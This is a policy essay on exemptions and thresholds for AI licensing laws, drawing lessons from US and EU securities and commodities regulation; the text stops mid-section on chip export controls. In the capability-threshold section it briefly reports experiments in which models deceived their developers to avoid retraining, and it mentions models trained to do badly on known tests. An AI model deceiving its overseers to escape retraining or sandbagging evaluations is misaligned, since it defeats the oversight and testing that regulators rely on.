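A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, which is a big advantage for a licensing law because the authority could then require permission before the model exists. A cloud company that rents out the chips could also check the developer's figure, at least roughly.

Training compute is a crude measure of danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research had shown models trained with more than 10^26 operations to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. SB 1047's supporters mostly defended the figure as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. A training-compute threshold also misses capable small models such as o1-mini, and it doesn't count how long a finished model works on each question, although more time often improves the answers.

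It is also unclear what counts as training. Nearly all of a model's training compute once went into the initial stage, in which it learns to predict text. By 2025, observers estimated that later stages used 10 to 20 per cent. Those stages can use text generated by other models, which also takes computing power to produce. Training runs also fail partway through, and developers have to restart them from an earlier point.

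Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the initial stage of training and 1.2 × 10^25 for later training. It uses another 1.5 × 10^25 to generate training data and 1 × 10^25 on a failed stretch of training that it has to repeat. If only the successful training counts, the total is 9.2 × 10^25, which is below the US threshold. If everything counts, the total is 1.17 × 10^26, which is above it. Even though the developer has hidden nothing, it has a strong interest in counting only the successful training.

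California's law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) toward its size threshold, but it leaves other questions about what to count open. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that states with the same threshold could answer those questions differently. One state might then cover a model that another exempts.

A threshold for each model also recreates the problem of the two pools. A developer could train one model for coding and another for biology, each with 6 × 10^25 operations, and neither would count as a frontier model. Adding up the compute of affiliated companies wouldn't help if a single company trained both. The law would have to count the developer's total training compute over a period, perhaps a year, as well as the compute used for each model.

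A spending threshold covers everything a developer works on, and accountants already know how to audit spending. The obvious way for a developer to stay below the threshold is to have someone else pay. If a developer spends $850 million of its own money and an investor gives it $300 million of computing power for free, its accounts might show it below a $1 billion threshold even though its research used $1.15 billion of resources. Drafters could address this by valuing donated or discounted computing at market prices. It is harder to stop a developer from classifying research staff as product staff, because an auditor might reasonably accept either label.

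Revenue is probably the easiest figure to verify, since companies already report it to tax authorities and investors. A revenue threshold can spare companies that couldn't afford to comply, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A developer that keeps its best model in-house may earn nothing from it directly. A revenue threshold can also take effect late. California uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer whose revenue jumped from $100 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 would not become a large developer until 2028. The law does combine the revenue of affiliated companies, which closes the gap that the SEC left open for affiliated pools.

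A threshold based on tested capability would address the concern most directly. A law could, for example, require a licence for any model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. But this would give developers a reason to test half-heartedly or to train a model to do badly on a known test. An outside tester with limited access might not notice either.

Test results also come too late to decide whether training should need permission. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that researchers still disagree about which results are worrying. For instance, some experiments have found models deceiving their developers to avoid retraining, but researchers dispute how well those experiments predict behaviour elsewhere. Capability tests therefore seem better for adding duties to a developer the authority already supervises than for deciding whom to supervise.

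### How a fixed line drifts

Even a perfectly measured compute threshold changes its meaning over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a result that needs C operations today needs

C / g^t

after t years. Suppose g is 3, which is close to an estimate Epoch AI published in 2024. A result that needs 10^26 operations today will need 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and about 1.1 × 10^25 in two. A month or so later, it will fall below the EU's line as well. The answer depends heavily on the rate. If efficiency only doubled each year, the figure after two years would be 2.5 × 10^25, and if it rose tenfold it would be 10^24.

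The exemption therefore expands to more capable models each year, even if the law doesn't change. With efficiency tripling annually, a model trained two years from now with just under 10^26 operations would be about as capable as one that needs 9 × 10^26 today. A legislature that chose 10^26 because it worried about the models that much compute can train today would by then be exempting considerably stronger ones.

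A test based on cost can make this worse. Critics of SB 1047 expected cheaper computing to bring ordinary models over its computing threshold, so the bill's sponsors added the requirement that training cost at least $100 million. Suppose 10^26 operations cost $100 million today and the price falls by 30 per cent a year. In two years, a developer could buy about 2 × 10^26 operations for that money. With efficiency gains included, the largest exempt model would be as capable as one that takes about 1.8 × 10^27 operations to train today. The amendment would have kept ordinary developers exempt, but the exemption would have covered more capable models each year.

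The usual reply is that the frontier moves up too. If the largest training run today uses 5 × 10^26 operations and the largest run grows fourfold each year, in two years it will use 8 × 10^27, or 80 times the threshold. The most capable models would therefore remain far above the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this reduces the risk of missing frontier models, but they worry that the threshold would then cover many models nowhere near the frontier, and that the authority would spend its limited time on them.

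The strength of this reply depends on what the licence is for. A fixed threshold works reasonably well if the main worry is that the newest models will do things nobody has seen before, because it keeps covering those models. But if the worry is a particular ability that would be dangerous in anyone's hands, growth at the frontier doesn't help, because models below the threshold will eventually have that ability too, and their developers will need no licence.

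By then, though, the authority would have had a couple of years to study that ability in licensed models. The drift wouldn't matter much if the ability had turned out to be harmless, but if it had turned out to be dangerous, the authority would need to be able to lower the threshold quickly. So drift is most worrying under a law that gives the authority no way to act on a danger it discovers.

The 5 per cent line in Regulation ATS avoids this kind of drift because it is a share of the market, so it rises with trading. An AI law could similarly cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. In the example, that line would rise from 5 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^26 in two years, which should keep the number of licensed models manageable. But the largest exempt model would improve even faster than under a fixed line, by a factor of 144 in today's terms (16 from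 larger training runs times 9 from efficiency). Developers might also not know where the line was, because competitors could keep the size of their largest runs secret.

Keeping the exempt models at a constant level of capability would require lowering the compute threshold by two-thirds each year, which would bring in more and more developers. No single threshold can hold both the number of licensees and the capability of exempt models steady while efficiency improves. I expect legislatures to prefer keeping the number of licensees steady, because too many licensees produce complaints straight away, whereas a dangerous exempt model may go unnoticed until it does harm.

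Under the Great American AI Act, the director of the government's AI testing centre would recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2028, and the Commerce Secretary could make rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. That deadline is about a year and a half after the draft appeared. If efficiency triples every year, the compute needed for a given result would fall by a factor of five in that time. The recommendations might also never be adopted. The SEC took seven years to lower its fair-access threshold, and its later plan to count affiliated pools together never became a rule.

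A statute could lower the threshold on a schedule unless the authority published reasons for holding it. For example, a threshold starting at 10^26 might halve each year. Efficiency is assumed to improve faster than that, so exempt models would still become more capable, but by a factor of 2.25 over two years instead of 9. The authority would have to explain any decision to let the exemption grow faster, which happens under a fixed threshold if the authority does nothing.

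## Attach conditions to exemptions and a power to withdraw them

A threshold that falls on a schedule slows the growth of an exemption, but it does nothing about exempt firms that mislead their customers or become as important as the licensed ones. To deal with those firms, an authority has to know what they are doing and be able to end the exemption. US financial law contains one exemption that came with reporting duties and a power to withdraw it, and another that came with very little of either.

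### What an ATS owes in return

An ATS is exempt from registering as an exchange only while it complies with Regulation ATS. If it stops complying, it loses the exemption and risks operating as an unregistered exchange, which is illegal. The SEC can therefore bring a case without first withdrawing the exemption.

The SEC's *Regulation of NMS Stock Alternative Trading Systems* (2018) describes the conditions as they had stood since 1998. A new system had to file a notice, called Form ATS, at least 20 days before it opened, describing the kinds of customer it would serve, what they would trade and how it would match their orders. The operator had to file again 20 days before any material change. It also had to report its trading volume within 30 days of the end of each quarter, and list every security traded and every customer that took part. It had to keep an audit trail, admit inspectors,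 and stop staff elsewhere in the firm from seeing customers' confidential orders.

The ban on using the word "exchange" in a system's name had a similar purpose. The SEC worried that investors would see the word and assume the venue had the oversight of a registered exchange.

Form ATS was a notice that did not need SEC approval. The 20 days gave SEC staff a chance to spot problems before the system opened, whereas a new exchange has to wait for the SEC to approve its application. That difference in speed was probably a large part of the exemption's value.

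As a further condition, FINRA requires each ATS to report its trades under its own identifier, separately from its operator's other activity, and publishes the volumes. The SEC could therefore calculate that 33 ATSs handled 11.4 per cent of the volume in listed shares in the first quarter of 2018, and that the largest handled 2.3 per cent.

The notes at the head of the rules, reproduced in Deloitte's *Regulation ATS*, exempt a system from all of these requirements if it trades only government securities and a few related instruments. The system must still obey the laws against fraud and manipulation.

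### The power to make a large venue register

The SEC also kept a power to end the exemption for a venue that had grown too important. Under Rule 3a1-1(b), it can consider making an ATS register as an exchange if, in three of the previous four quarters, the system handled either

- at least 50 per cent of the dollar volume in any one security and at least 5 per cent in a whole class of securities, such as shares, or
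- at least 40 per cent of the dollar volume in a whole class.

A system that handled 60 per cent of the trading in one small company's shares but only 1 per cent of all share trading would meet neither test.

A system that exceeds the limits keeps its exemption unless the SEC notifies it, lets it respond, and then finds that the exemption is no longer necessary or appropriate in the public interest, or is inconsistent with protecting investors. The SEC said in 1998 that this might happen if a system dominated an important part of the market and competition couldn't be relied on to keep its trading fair. But the SEC doesn't have to start this process. When it adopted the rule, it believed that some systems were already over the limits, and it decided that none of them needed to register.

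The SEC does not appear to have used the power since. It has had little opportunity among stock venues, because a venue with 2.3 per cent of share volume falls far short of either test. Even a merger of all 33 ATSs operating in early 2018 would have fallen far below the 40 per cent line. An unused power can still work if firms stay small to avoid it, but these firms were too far below the thresholds to need to limit their growth.

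Lower limits wouldn't have helped much, because the rule measures one venue at a time and off-exchange trading was spread across dozens of dark pools and dealers.

The power might have mattered more for government debt. LegalFix's *Exemption from the definition of "Exchange" under Section 3(a)(1) of the Act* lists seven classes of securities, and US Treasury securities aren't among them. The SEC (2020) proposed to add Treasuries and the debt of government agencies. It reported that a single ATS had traded $15.6 trillion of government securities in the last quarter of 2019. That was about $250 billion a day, or roughly 30 per cent of the $835 billion traded on an average day in the second half of the year. Most of the system's trading was in recently issued Treasuries, so its share of the Treasury market alone may have been higher.

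CME Group, which owns the Treasury trading system BrokerTec, was among those that raised concerns about making large systems register. The SEC's *Amendments Regarding the Definition of "Exchange" and Alternative Trading Systems* (2022) revived much of the 2020 plan but left this part out. Evidently, it is hard to extend a withdrawal power once the affected firms are large enough to object.

### What customers could not see

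Until 2018 the SEC treated everything on Form ATS as confidential. SEC staff, state authorities and bodies like FINRA could read the filings, but the customers who sent orders to a dark pool could not. They had to rely on what the operator told them, and several operators gave them false information.

| Operator | Date of settlement | Conduct | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | October 2011 | Told customers that their orders met those of other investors, when its own trading affiliate filled most of them | $1 million, plus $100,000 from each of two executives |
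| UBS | January 2015 | Promoted a special order type almost entirely to market makers and high-speed traders, who could use prices in fractions of a cent to get ahead of other customers | $14.4 million |
| ITG | August 2015 | Ran a secret trading desk that used live information about customers' orders | $20.3 million |
| Barclays | January 2016 | Said it policed its pool for predatory traders, but overrode its own monitoring system for some of them | $70 million, half of it to New York State |
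| Credit Suisse | January 2016 | Misdescribed how it rated the traders in its pools, and accepted illegal orders priced in fractions of a cent | $84.3 million, including New York's share |

The payments total about $190 million. All five firms were supposed to meet the exemption's conditions, and the SEC had the power to inspect them throughout. Enforcement was still slow. ITG's desk closed in 2011, four years before the settlement.

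A public filing that listed every order type would have shown customers the one that UBS was quietly offering to high-speed traders. Public filings would have helped less with ITG, which was hiding a whole trading desk and might have lied on a public form too. Still, a false public statement is easier to catch than a false private one, because former employees, competitors and customers can compare it with what they know.

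The same cases show why an operator's other businesses matter. The SEC observed that many ATSs belonged to brokers that also traded for themselves and controlled who could enter the pool, how it matched orders and who could see the confidential data. Exchanges have rules that restrict their ties to the firms that trade on them. The exemption had no such restriction, only a duty to protect customers' information.

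### The public form and what the SEC cut from it

In July 2018 the SEC replaced the confidential notice for systems that trade listed shares with a public one, Form ATS-N, which is available on its website. An operator now has to explain its order types, its fees, how it groups customers and whether it treats some better than others. It must also disclose how its own trading desks and affiliates use the pool.

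The SEC's final rule was weaker than its 2015 proposal. Under the proposal, a system could not have used the exemption until the SEC declared its form effective. As Forneret (2018) explained, the final rule makes the form effective automatically after a review period unless the SEC objects. So if the SEC is slow or short of staff, the venue opens anyway. The rule did add a power for the SEC to suspend, limit or revoke a stock ATS's exemption after a hearing, whatever the size of the ATS.

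The SEC also narrowed what operators must disclose about their affiliates, to cover only those that can send orders into the pool or direct them there. It dropped a requirement to file the materials operators give customers, such as manuals, FAQs and marketing brochures. This was an odd requirement to drop so soon after the Barclays case, which was largely about what the bank had said in its marketing.

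Some firms commenting on the proposal wanted even less, and suggested that the SEC just publish the old form. The exchange company CBOE, by contrast, doubted that ATSs were worth the unequal regulation they had created. The SEC expected that some ATSs might close because of the extra burden.

Few seem to have done so, since the number of stock ATSs and their share of trading were about the same in 2025. Public disclosure evidently didn't ruin the business, but it didn't send trading back to the exchanges either. Wholesalers don't have to file the form.

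### Venues that outgrew the exemption

The exemption also let new markets start without heavy burdens, as the SEC had hoped in 1998. BATS and the two Direct Edge networks, for example, operated as exempt systems before they became exchanges. BATS opened in 2006 and became an exchange less than three years later. The Direct Edge networks are now Cboe's EDGA and EDGX exchanges. IEX opened as a dark pool in 2013 and won approval as an exchange in 2016.

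When the SEC proposed Regulation ATS, there were eight registered exchanges. By March 2018 there were 21, 12 of which traded listed shares. Without the exemption, some of the newcomers would have needed SEC approval, a rulebook and a self-policing operation before they had any customers, and might never have started.

These venues chose to register with the SEC as exchanges, presumably for the privileges that come with exchange status. Most dark pools have kept their exemption, probably because their operators value the freedom to turn customers away. Exempt firms seem to become licensed when the licence offers something that a growing firm wants.

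The SEC also said in 1998 that an exchange could generally give up its registration and become an alternative trading system. It planned to consider special rules that would have let it decide whether to stop particular exchanges from doing so.

### The Enron loophole

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) supervises US trading in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. In December 2000 Congress exempted electronic energy exchanges from most of the CFTC's oversight. Critics called the exemption the "Enron loophole" because Enron, an energy trader that collapsed in an accounting scandal a year later, was among those that had asked for it.

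By 2006 Americans traded natural gas mainly on two exchanges. The New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX) was fully regulated. It had to monitor the size of its traders' positions and could order traders to reduce them. The Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) operated under the exemption, with no position limits or routine government supervision.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Excessive Speculation in the Natural Gas Market* (2007) analysed millions of trades and found that traders used the contracts ICE called swaps in the same way as those NYMEX called futures. Their prices were virtually identical until the last half hour before a contract expired.

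Amaranth, a hedge fund with $8 billion, was the biggest trader in both. NYMEX reviewed any trader with more than 12,000 contracts for a single month, and Amaranth held as many as 100,000. That was equal to a trillion cubic feet of gas, or about 5 per cent of what the country used in a year. At times it held 40 per cent of outstanding NYMEX contracts for the coming winter, and as much as 75 per cent of those for November.

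In August 2006 NYMEX told Amaranth to reduce its positions in the September and October contracts. Amaranth did so, and increased the same positions on ICE. Its total didn't fall, and within days it was growing again. By the end of the month Amaranth had bet on a lower price with nearly 100,000 September contracts, mostly on ICE, and nearly 90,000 October contracts across the two exchanges. Each contract covered 10,000 units of gas, so a change of one cent in the price was worth

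100,000 × 10,000 × $0.01 = $10 million

Amaranth's chief energy trader predicted in an email that the CFTC would ask about a jump in the price of the September contract. Another trader pointed out that most of the trades had been swaps on ICE, and wrote, "Until they monitor swaps no big deal."

Starting at the end of August, Amaranth lost more than $2 billion on gas in about three weeks and had to sell everything. The price of gas for October delivery fell from $8.45 in late July to under $4.80 in September. The gap between the March and April 2007 prices, which Amaranth's trades had pushed unusually wide, shrank from nearly $2.50 to less than 60 cents. Supply and demand had hardly changed meanwhile. The Subcommittee concluded that utilities and other buyers had paid inflated prices that summer for their winter gas and passed much of the cost on to households.

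The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations argued that people who overpaid for gas were harmed, in reply to observers who saw the collapse as proof that the market worked because a reckless trader had failed without bringing down anyone else. A better objection to closing the loophole is that oversight of the regulated market had also failed. NYMEX had let Amaranth build up 40 per cent of the exchange's winter contracts before acting, and the CFTC concentrated on contracts that were about to expire. Closing the loophole earlier might not have stopped Amaranth from growing, but it would have stopped the move to ICE that defeated NYMEX's order.

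The exemption also prevented NYMEX and the CFTC from seeing traders' full positions. NYMEX had no routine access to its traders' positions on ICE, so it judged whether Amaranth was too big from only part of its holdings. Amaranth's full holdings became clear only afterwards, when Senate staff combined the records of both exchanges.

In June 2006, about two months before Amaranth moved its positions, the Subcommittee had recommended giving the CFTC authority over electronic energy exchanges. Congress did not act until the 2008 farm bill, which extended regulation to contracts on exempt exchanges that serve a "significant price discovery function". To identify these contracts, the CFTC was to consider whether a contract's price was linked to that of a regulated contract, whether traders moved between the two to profit from price differences, whether others used it as a reference price, and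 whether it traded in large enough amounts. An exempt exchange with such a contract had to watch for manipulation, limit positions and report its large traders. The CFTC made this finding for ICE's main gas contract in July 2009, almost three years after Amaranth collapsed. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US reform after the financial crisis, then abolished the exempt category.

The 2008 test was better than the SEC's in one respect, because it was based on how much the exempt activity affected the regulated market. ICE's gas contract would have met it in 2006 whatever percentage of all energy trading it represented. The larger difference is that the SEC could withdraw its exemption itself, though it seems never to have needed to for shares. The CFTC had to wait for Congress to give it the power it needed.

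### An exemption for small developers and research

An AI licensing law will need exemptions for small developers and for research, if only because both would otherwise have to pay for a process designed for the largest companies. Suppose a law requires a licence to train or use any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold. An exemption could cover models between that threshold and the 10^26 operations set in the state laws. The wording below is an illustration, and its numbers are starting points.

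> (1) A developer does not need a licence while it and its affiliates use no more than 10^26 operations in total to train models in any twelve months. A developer above this cap does not need a licence for research on a model that stays inside its organisation, cannot reach sensitive systems and uses no more computing than the authority permits.
>
> (2) At least 20 days before training a model under this exemption, or starting research on one, the developer must file a notice describing the model's purpose, the computing the developer expects to use, who will supply it, who will have access to the model and how the developer will secure it. The developer must update the notice before any material change.
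>
> (3) Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, the developer must report the computing it used, the number of people with access, the results of any tests for dangerous capabilities, and any serious incident. It must keep records that allow the authority to check these reports, and must admit inspectors.
>
> (4) The developer must not describe itself or its model as licensed or approved. It must file a copy of any safety statement it makes to customers.
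>
> (5) The exemption ends two years after the first notice unless the developer renews it. A developer that held a licence in the previous two years may use the exemption for small developers only with the authority's consent.
>
> (6) The authority must open a review within 30 days if a model under this exemption performs as well as any licensed model on the authority's tests for dangerous capabilities, or if the developer breaks a condition. It may suspend the exemption during the review for up to 60 days. After hearing the developer, it may limit or end the exemption, and must publish its reasons.

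The notice and the quarterly report follow Regulation ATS closely, including the deadlines. Like Form ATS, the notice isn't an application, so a start-up can begin on the twenty-first day even if the authority hasn't replied. If a model in this size range could do catastrophic harm, 20 days' warning wouldn't be much protection, and the legislature should lower the cap rather than rely on notices and reports.

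Subsection (4) requires developers to file the kind of material that the SEC decided not to collect. A hospital choosing an exempt model can't inspect how the developer tested it, just as a pension fund couldn't inspect Barclays' monitoring system. If the developer has to file its safety claims, the authority can compare them with the quarterly test results.

It is harder to decide how much of this should be public. Secrecy hurt dark pool customers, but a detailed account of what a model can do with dangerous viruses could help people who want to cause harm, and a small company's research plans are among the few things it has that a large competitor might want to copy. The authority could publish the developer's name, the size of the model and the safety claims, and keep the test results and technical details confidential. That is less than Form ATS-N requires, but it would give customers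 some information to check.

Regulation ATS has no equivalent of the expiry date. An ATS can use the exemption indefinitely, so anyone who wants to narrow it has to get a new rule adopted over the opposition of the firms that depend on it. An expiry date makes the developer reapply and limits how long a mistaken exemption can last. The term is short because a fixed cap goes out of date quickly as training becomes more efficient. The cap should therefore expire too, unless the authority publishes reasons for keeping it.

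Expiry creates uncertainty. Investors may hesitate to fund a company whose legal position lasts only two years, and a developer near the end of its term might rush its work. Automatic renewal for developers that have met every condition would remove most of that uncertainty, but it would also defeat part of the purpose of expiry.

The trigger in subsection (6) is based partly on the 2008 energy law. It depends on whether an exempt model has the abilities that led the legislature to license other models, regardless of how large its developer has become. When the trigger is met, the authority must open a review, whereas the SEC's rule leaves that decision to the SEC. The authority can still find that nothing is wrong, as the SEC did in 1998, but it has to carry out the review and explain its decision.

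A capability trigger gives developers a reason to test their models poorly, so the authority would need to run some tests itself, perhaps on a random sample of exempt models and on any whose computing use rises sharply.

Suspending a developer before a hearing is harsh, and a mistake could put a small company out of business. A start-up that spends $2 million a month on staff and computing would lose about $4 million during a 60-day suspension. The SEC, by contrast, must hear from an ATS before requiring it to register. Treating AI developers more harshly seems justified only if the danger is serious and immediate, so a sensible law would reserve suspension for the capability trigger and deliberate breaches. It would let a developer that filed a report a week late keep operating during the review.

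Research by large developers needs the closest monitoring. The broker-dealers that ran dark pools had other businesses that could profit from what happened inside them, and a frontier developer's research similarly contributes to its commercial products. ITG's trading desk acted contrary to what the firm told customers. A developer could likewise describe a project as research in its notice while its programmers relied on the model every day. The quarterly count of people with access is mainly meant to catch this. If a research model has 30 users in March and 2,000 in September, it is probably no longer being used only for research.

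(The withdrawal power is of little use once a developer has published a model's weights, so open-weight release needs conditions of its own.)

### Seeing exempt activity grow

Notices would give the authority a register of exempt developers, which is more than the CFTC had for traders on ICE. If each developer and model had its own identifier, as each ATS has in FINRA's reports, the authority could add up exempt activity and publish the total every quarter.

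The authority should publish the amount of exempt training as well as its share of the total. Suppose licensed developers use 9 × 10^27 operations for training in a year and exempt ones use 10^27, or 10 per cent of the total. The next year, licensed training grows fourfold and exempt training triples. The exempt share falls to 7.7 per cent, so an authority that followed only the share would conclude that the exemption was shrinking.

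But a register contains only the developers that file. Cloud companies could supply an independent check by reporting customers who rent a large amount of computing. A customer that rented 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would need about 29 days to reach 10^25 operations. At $2 an hour for each chip, it would pay about $14 million. A cloud company would notice a customer of that size and could report the name and the amount at little extra cost. The authority would then look for names in the cloud reports that are missing from the register.

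The reporting level affects whether the authority can detect a developer that splits its training across cloud companies. Suppose a developer rents 4 × 10^25 operations from each of three companies and uses all of it for training, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26, which is over the cap. If cloud companies report customers above 5 × 10^25, none of the three reports this developer. If they report customers above 10^25, all three do, and the authority can add the figures together. NYMEX couldn't add up Amaranth's positions across both exchanges, so the Senate investigators recommended that the CFTC monitor traders' combined positions on the two.

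Cloud reports would miss developers that own their chips, so S.5616 would also have required owners of large data centres to report those facilities. Cloud reports also can't show whether a customer was training a model, running one, or doing something unrelated such as forecasting the weather. Many of the customers reported would therefore be false alarms, and someone would have to check each one by phone or inspection. Customers with nothing to do with AI might reasonably object to the government receiving a list of their computing bills.

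The paperwork looks affordable. To take invented figures, if 200 exempt developers each spent 40 hours a year on notices and 20 hours on each quarterly report, at $150 an hour, they would spend $18,000 each, or $3.6 million in total. For a developer that has just spent $14 million on computing, $18,000 adds about 0.1%. If the authority needed 30 people at $250,000 each to read the reports, follow up the cloud data and run tests, it would spend another $7.5 million a year. The testing could easily cost much more, but these figures suggest that monitoring an exemption is cheap compared with licensing every developer it covers.

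The authority's share of the cost is the most likely to go unpaid. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the CFTC had outdated technology, a shrinking staff and a flat budget. It noted that the CFTC was almost the only federal financial regulator that couldn't charge fees to the markets it supervised, and wanted Congress to allow such fees. An AI law could charge licensed developers fees from the start. If there were five, each would pay $1.5 million of the $7.5 million annual cost, and they would have their own reasons to want exempt developers monitored.

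## Predict where activity goes when an exemption closes

When an exemption closes, customers may move to another exempt route instead of returning to licensed ones. The EU tested this on a large scale in 2018, when it barred hundreds of shares from dark pools on the same day.

### Europe's cap on dark trading

MiFID II, the EU's rulebook for securities markets, took effect in January 2018 and ended brokers' in-house crossing networks, in which a broker matched its customers' orders with each other under lighter rules than those for trading venues. A broker could still fill the orders from its own account as a "systematic internaliser", the EU's term for a dealer that does this regularly. In a 2020 review, ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, reported that the number of these dealers in shares had risen from ten to more than 70. Some of that rise was relabelling. Johann, Putnins and colleagues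 (2019) point out in *Quasi-Dark Trading* that firms could no longer choose whether to classify themselves this way, so some trades only moved from one reporting category to another.

MiFID II also capped dark trading in each share. If one venue's dark trades exceeded 4 per cent of the share's total EU volume over twelve months, that venue had to stop dark trading in it for six months. If all venues together exceeded 8 per cent, they all had to stop. Large trades were exempt, and the minimum size to qualify ranged from €15,000 to €650,000 depending on the share.

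Incomplete data delayed the first suspensions until 12 March 2018, which made it easier to separate their effects from those of the other new rules. Johann and colleagues studied 1,082 shares, 614 of them suspended under the 8 per cent cap. Continuous displayed trading lost market share in the suspended shares but lost much more in the others, so something else was pulling trading away at the same time. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore have been misleading.

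They therefore compared the two groups' changes, giving more weight to unsuspended shares that had looked likely to be suspended. As a check, they compared shares just above the 8 per cent threshold with shares just below it.

Before the ban, the dark pools it affected handled 5.25 per cent of trading in the suspended shares. Afterwards they handled none. The main comparison found these gains elsewhere:

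| Where trading went | Gain in market share (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Frequent batch auctions | 1.3 |
| Continuous displayed markets | About 1 |
| Dealers trading for their own account | 0.8 |
| Large dark trades | 0.6 |

Nearly three-quarters of these gains went to places less transparent than a displayed market. The check near the 8 per cent line confirmed the gains for batch auctions and large trades, but its estimates for dealers and displayed markets were too uncertain to show that either changed.

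A frequent batch auction collects orders for a fraction of a second and then trades them all at one price. Traders see a likely price and volume while orders are being collected, but almost nothing before then. European law nevertheless classed these auctions as displayed trading, so they didn't count towards the cap. Venue operators had expected the cap and launched new auctions and large-trade systems in time for it.

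The best evidence that traders treated the auctions as a replacement comes from what happened when the ban ended. Guagliano, Guillaumie and colleagues (2020), in *DVC mechanism*, followed 608 shares that were suspended from March to September 2018. The auctions' share of trading rose from 0.7 per cent in January to over 4 per cent in August. When the ban lifted, dark trading jumped back to almost 4 per cent and the auctions slipped to 3 per cent. (These figures leave out dealers and large trades.)

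Guagliano and colleagues were more positive about the ban than Johann and colleagues. They estimated that it raised turnover in continuous trading and conventional auctions by about 10 per cent, and found that trading there became easier and cheaper. In Johann and colleagues' study, displayed markets had a little under half of the trading in suspended shares, so a one-percentage-point gain is only about 2 per cent more trading. The studies covered different periods and defined displayed trading differently, which may explain part of the gap but probably not all.

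Johann and colleagues found no change in the cost of trading on displayed markets, and slightly less efficient prices. *Banning Dark Pools* (2021), published by Britain's financial regulator, found that neither the ban nor its later suspension significantly changed the cost of large UK trades. Batch auctions made these trades cheaper, but only while the dark pools were closed. The ban may have changed so little because the auctions were nearly as good as the dark pools they replaced.

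Companies cluster just below reporting thresholds, but Johann and colleagues saw no obvious bunching of shares just under the 8 per cent cap. The cap measured all venues together over a year, so no single venue could control the total. A cap on the total amount of exempt AI training would be similarly hard to manipulate, though one developer's growth could end the exemption for everyone.

### When only one pool closed

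*Competing for dark trades*, by Irvine and Karmaziene, examined 141 suspensions under the 4 per cent cap between 2018 and 2022 and found that traders mostly didn't move to another dark pool. Dark trading in the affected share fell by more than half, even though every share had at least one other active pool. Johann and colleagues left the cap out of their study because they expected traders to move.

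The likely reason is that when the biggest pool closed, orders scattered among several small ones and rarely found a match. Where only one other pool remained active, traders knew where to go, but that pool still picked up only 7 per cent of the lost volume.

Batch auctions were a good replacement for the closed pool even though they look quite different from it, while the pool that most resembled it on paper was a poor one. A drafter who used legal categories to predict where activity would move would have predicted the opposite.

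### The simpler cap

A 2024 law replaced the double cap with a single cap of 7 per cent across the EU. The agreed text, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), explains that the old 4 per cent limit let dark trading continue on other venues until the total reached 8 per cent, which complicated monitoring and enforcement. The new cap applies only to trades priced from another market, such as midpoint trades, and no longer covers negotiated trades. ESMA's *Publication of the first single volume cap data* announced the first results for October 2025, with suspensions of three months instead of six.

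This change made the rule easier to run but left batch auctions and dealers outside it. Dealers quoted in Global Trading's *ESMA transparency changes set to backfire, SIs say* predicted that more dark volume would move to the auctions. But the law requires ESMA to consider whether to scrap the cap or extend it to other systems that take their prices from elsewhere.

ESMA's *Call for evidence on the market structure of European equity markets* (2026) shows large changes in trading outside the cap that would barely show up in data on the capped category alone. Dark trading on venues, the capped category, averaged 4.4 per cent of turnover in 2022 and 4.9 per cent in 2025. Over the same period, batch auctions doubled from 3.1 to 6.2 per cent. Dealers' share rose from 5.1 per cent at the start of 2022 to 10 per cent at the end of 2025, while continuous displayed trading fell from about 54 to 45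 per cent.

The cap may not have caused this growth. The new cap seems to have had little effect so far. Midpoint dark trading dipped during the first suspensions but returned to its earlier level after the second round began in January 2026. ESMA saw no sign of a switch to other exemptions, but wants more time before drawing conclusions.

### Where trading did return

Canada got a different result without a ban. From October 2012, a dark order that traded with a small incoming order had to beat the best displayed price by a full cent, or by half a cent if the spread was only one cent. CFA Institute describes this as the first broad "trade-at" rule. Such a rule stops a venue from matching the best public price unless the venue was displaying that price itself.

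Comerton-Forde, Malinova and Park (2016), in *Regulating Dark Trading*, found that dark trading fell from 9.3 to 5.4 per cent of dollar volume within weeks, not counting large prearranged trades. Nearly all the drop came from one pool, which fell from 4.6 to 0.8 per cent. In that pool, professional intermediaries had been filling small investors' orders, much as American wholesalers do. Once they had to give up a cent, the business was no longer profitable. A second pool, where investors mostly traded with each other, stayed at 2.5 per cent.

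Brokers sent retail investors' orders to the displayed market with the lowest fee, where retail investors' share of trading rose from about 15 to 30 per cent. High-speed traders followed those orders and posted more of their own there, which anyone could trade against.

The price rule worked partly because other rules left brokers few other places to send their orders. An older Canadian rule already required them to send most small orders to a public market instead of filling them in-house. When some brokers later looked into selling their orders to American wholesalers, the regulator issued guidance in 2014 that effectively banned this practice.

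Comerton-Forde and colleagues found that, under the rule, retail investors got less price improvement in total, their brokers paid higher fees and institutions' large orders became more expensive to fill. Foley and Putnins concluded that the rule widened spreads, but Comerton-Forde and colleagues object that that study lumped together pools that the rule affected very differently. The dark pools also adapted. Flanagan (2014), in *Canadian Dark Pools Adapt to Market Change*, reported that the dark pool MatchNow had changed its pricing and grown from 2.5 to about 3.5 per cent of the market.

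The US tried a trade-at rule on a group of smaller companies' shares in a pilot that began in 2016. A study by Farley and others, as summarised by Guagliano and colleagues, found that dark trading fell but displayed trading changed only modestly. So a trade-at rule doesn't guarantee that a lot of trading will return to the exchanges.

### Chips built to the line

The chipmaker Nvidia responded similarly to US export controls on AI chips, but it designed new products to fit each rule, whereas European traders mostly moved to services that already existed or were close to launch.

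In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. Under the main test, a chip needed a licence only if it met two thresholds. The first was a processing score of 4,800, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips.

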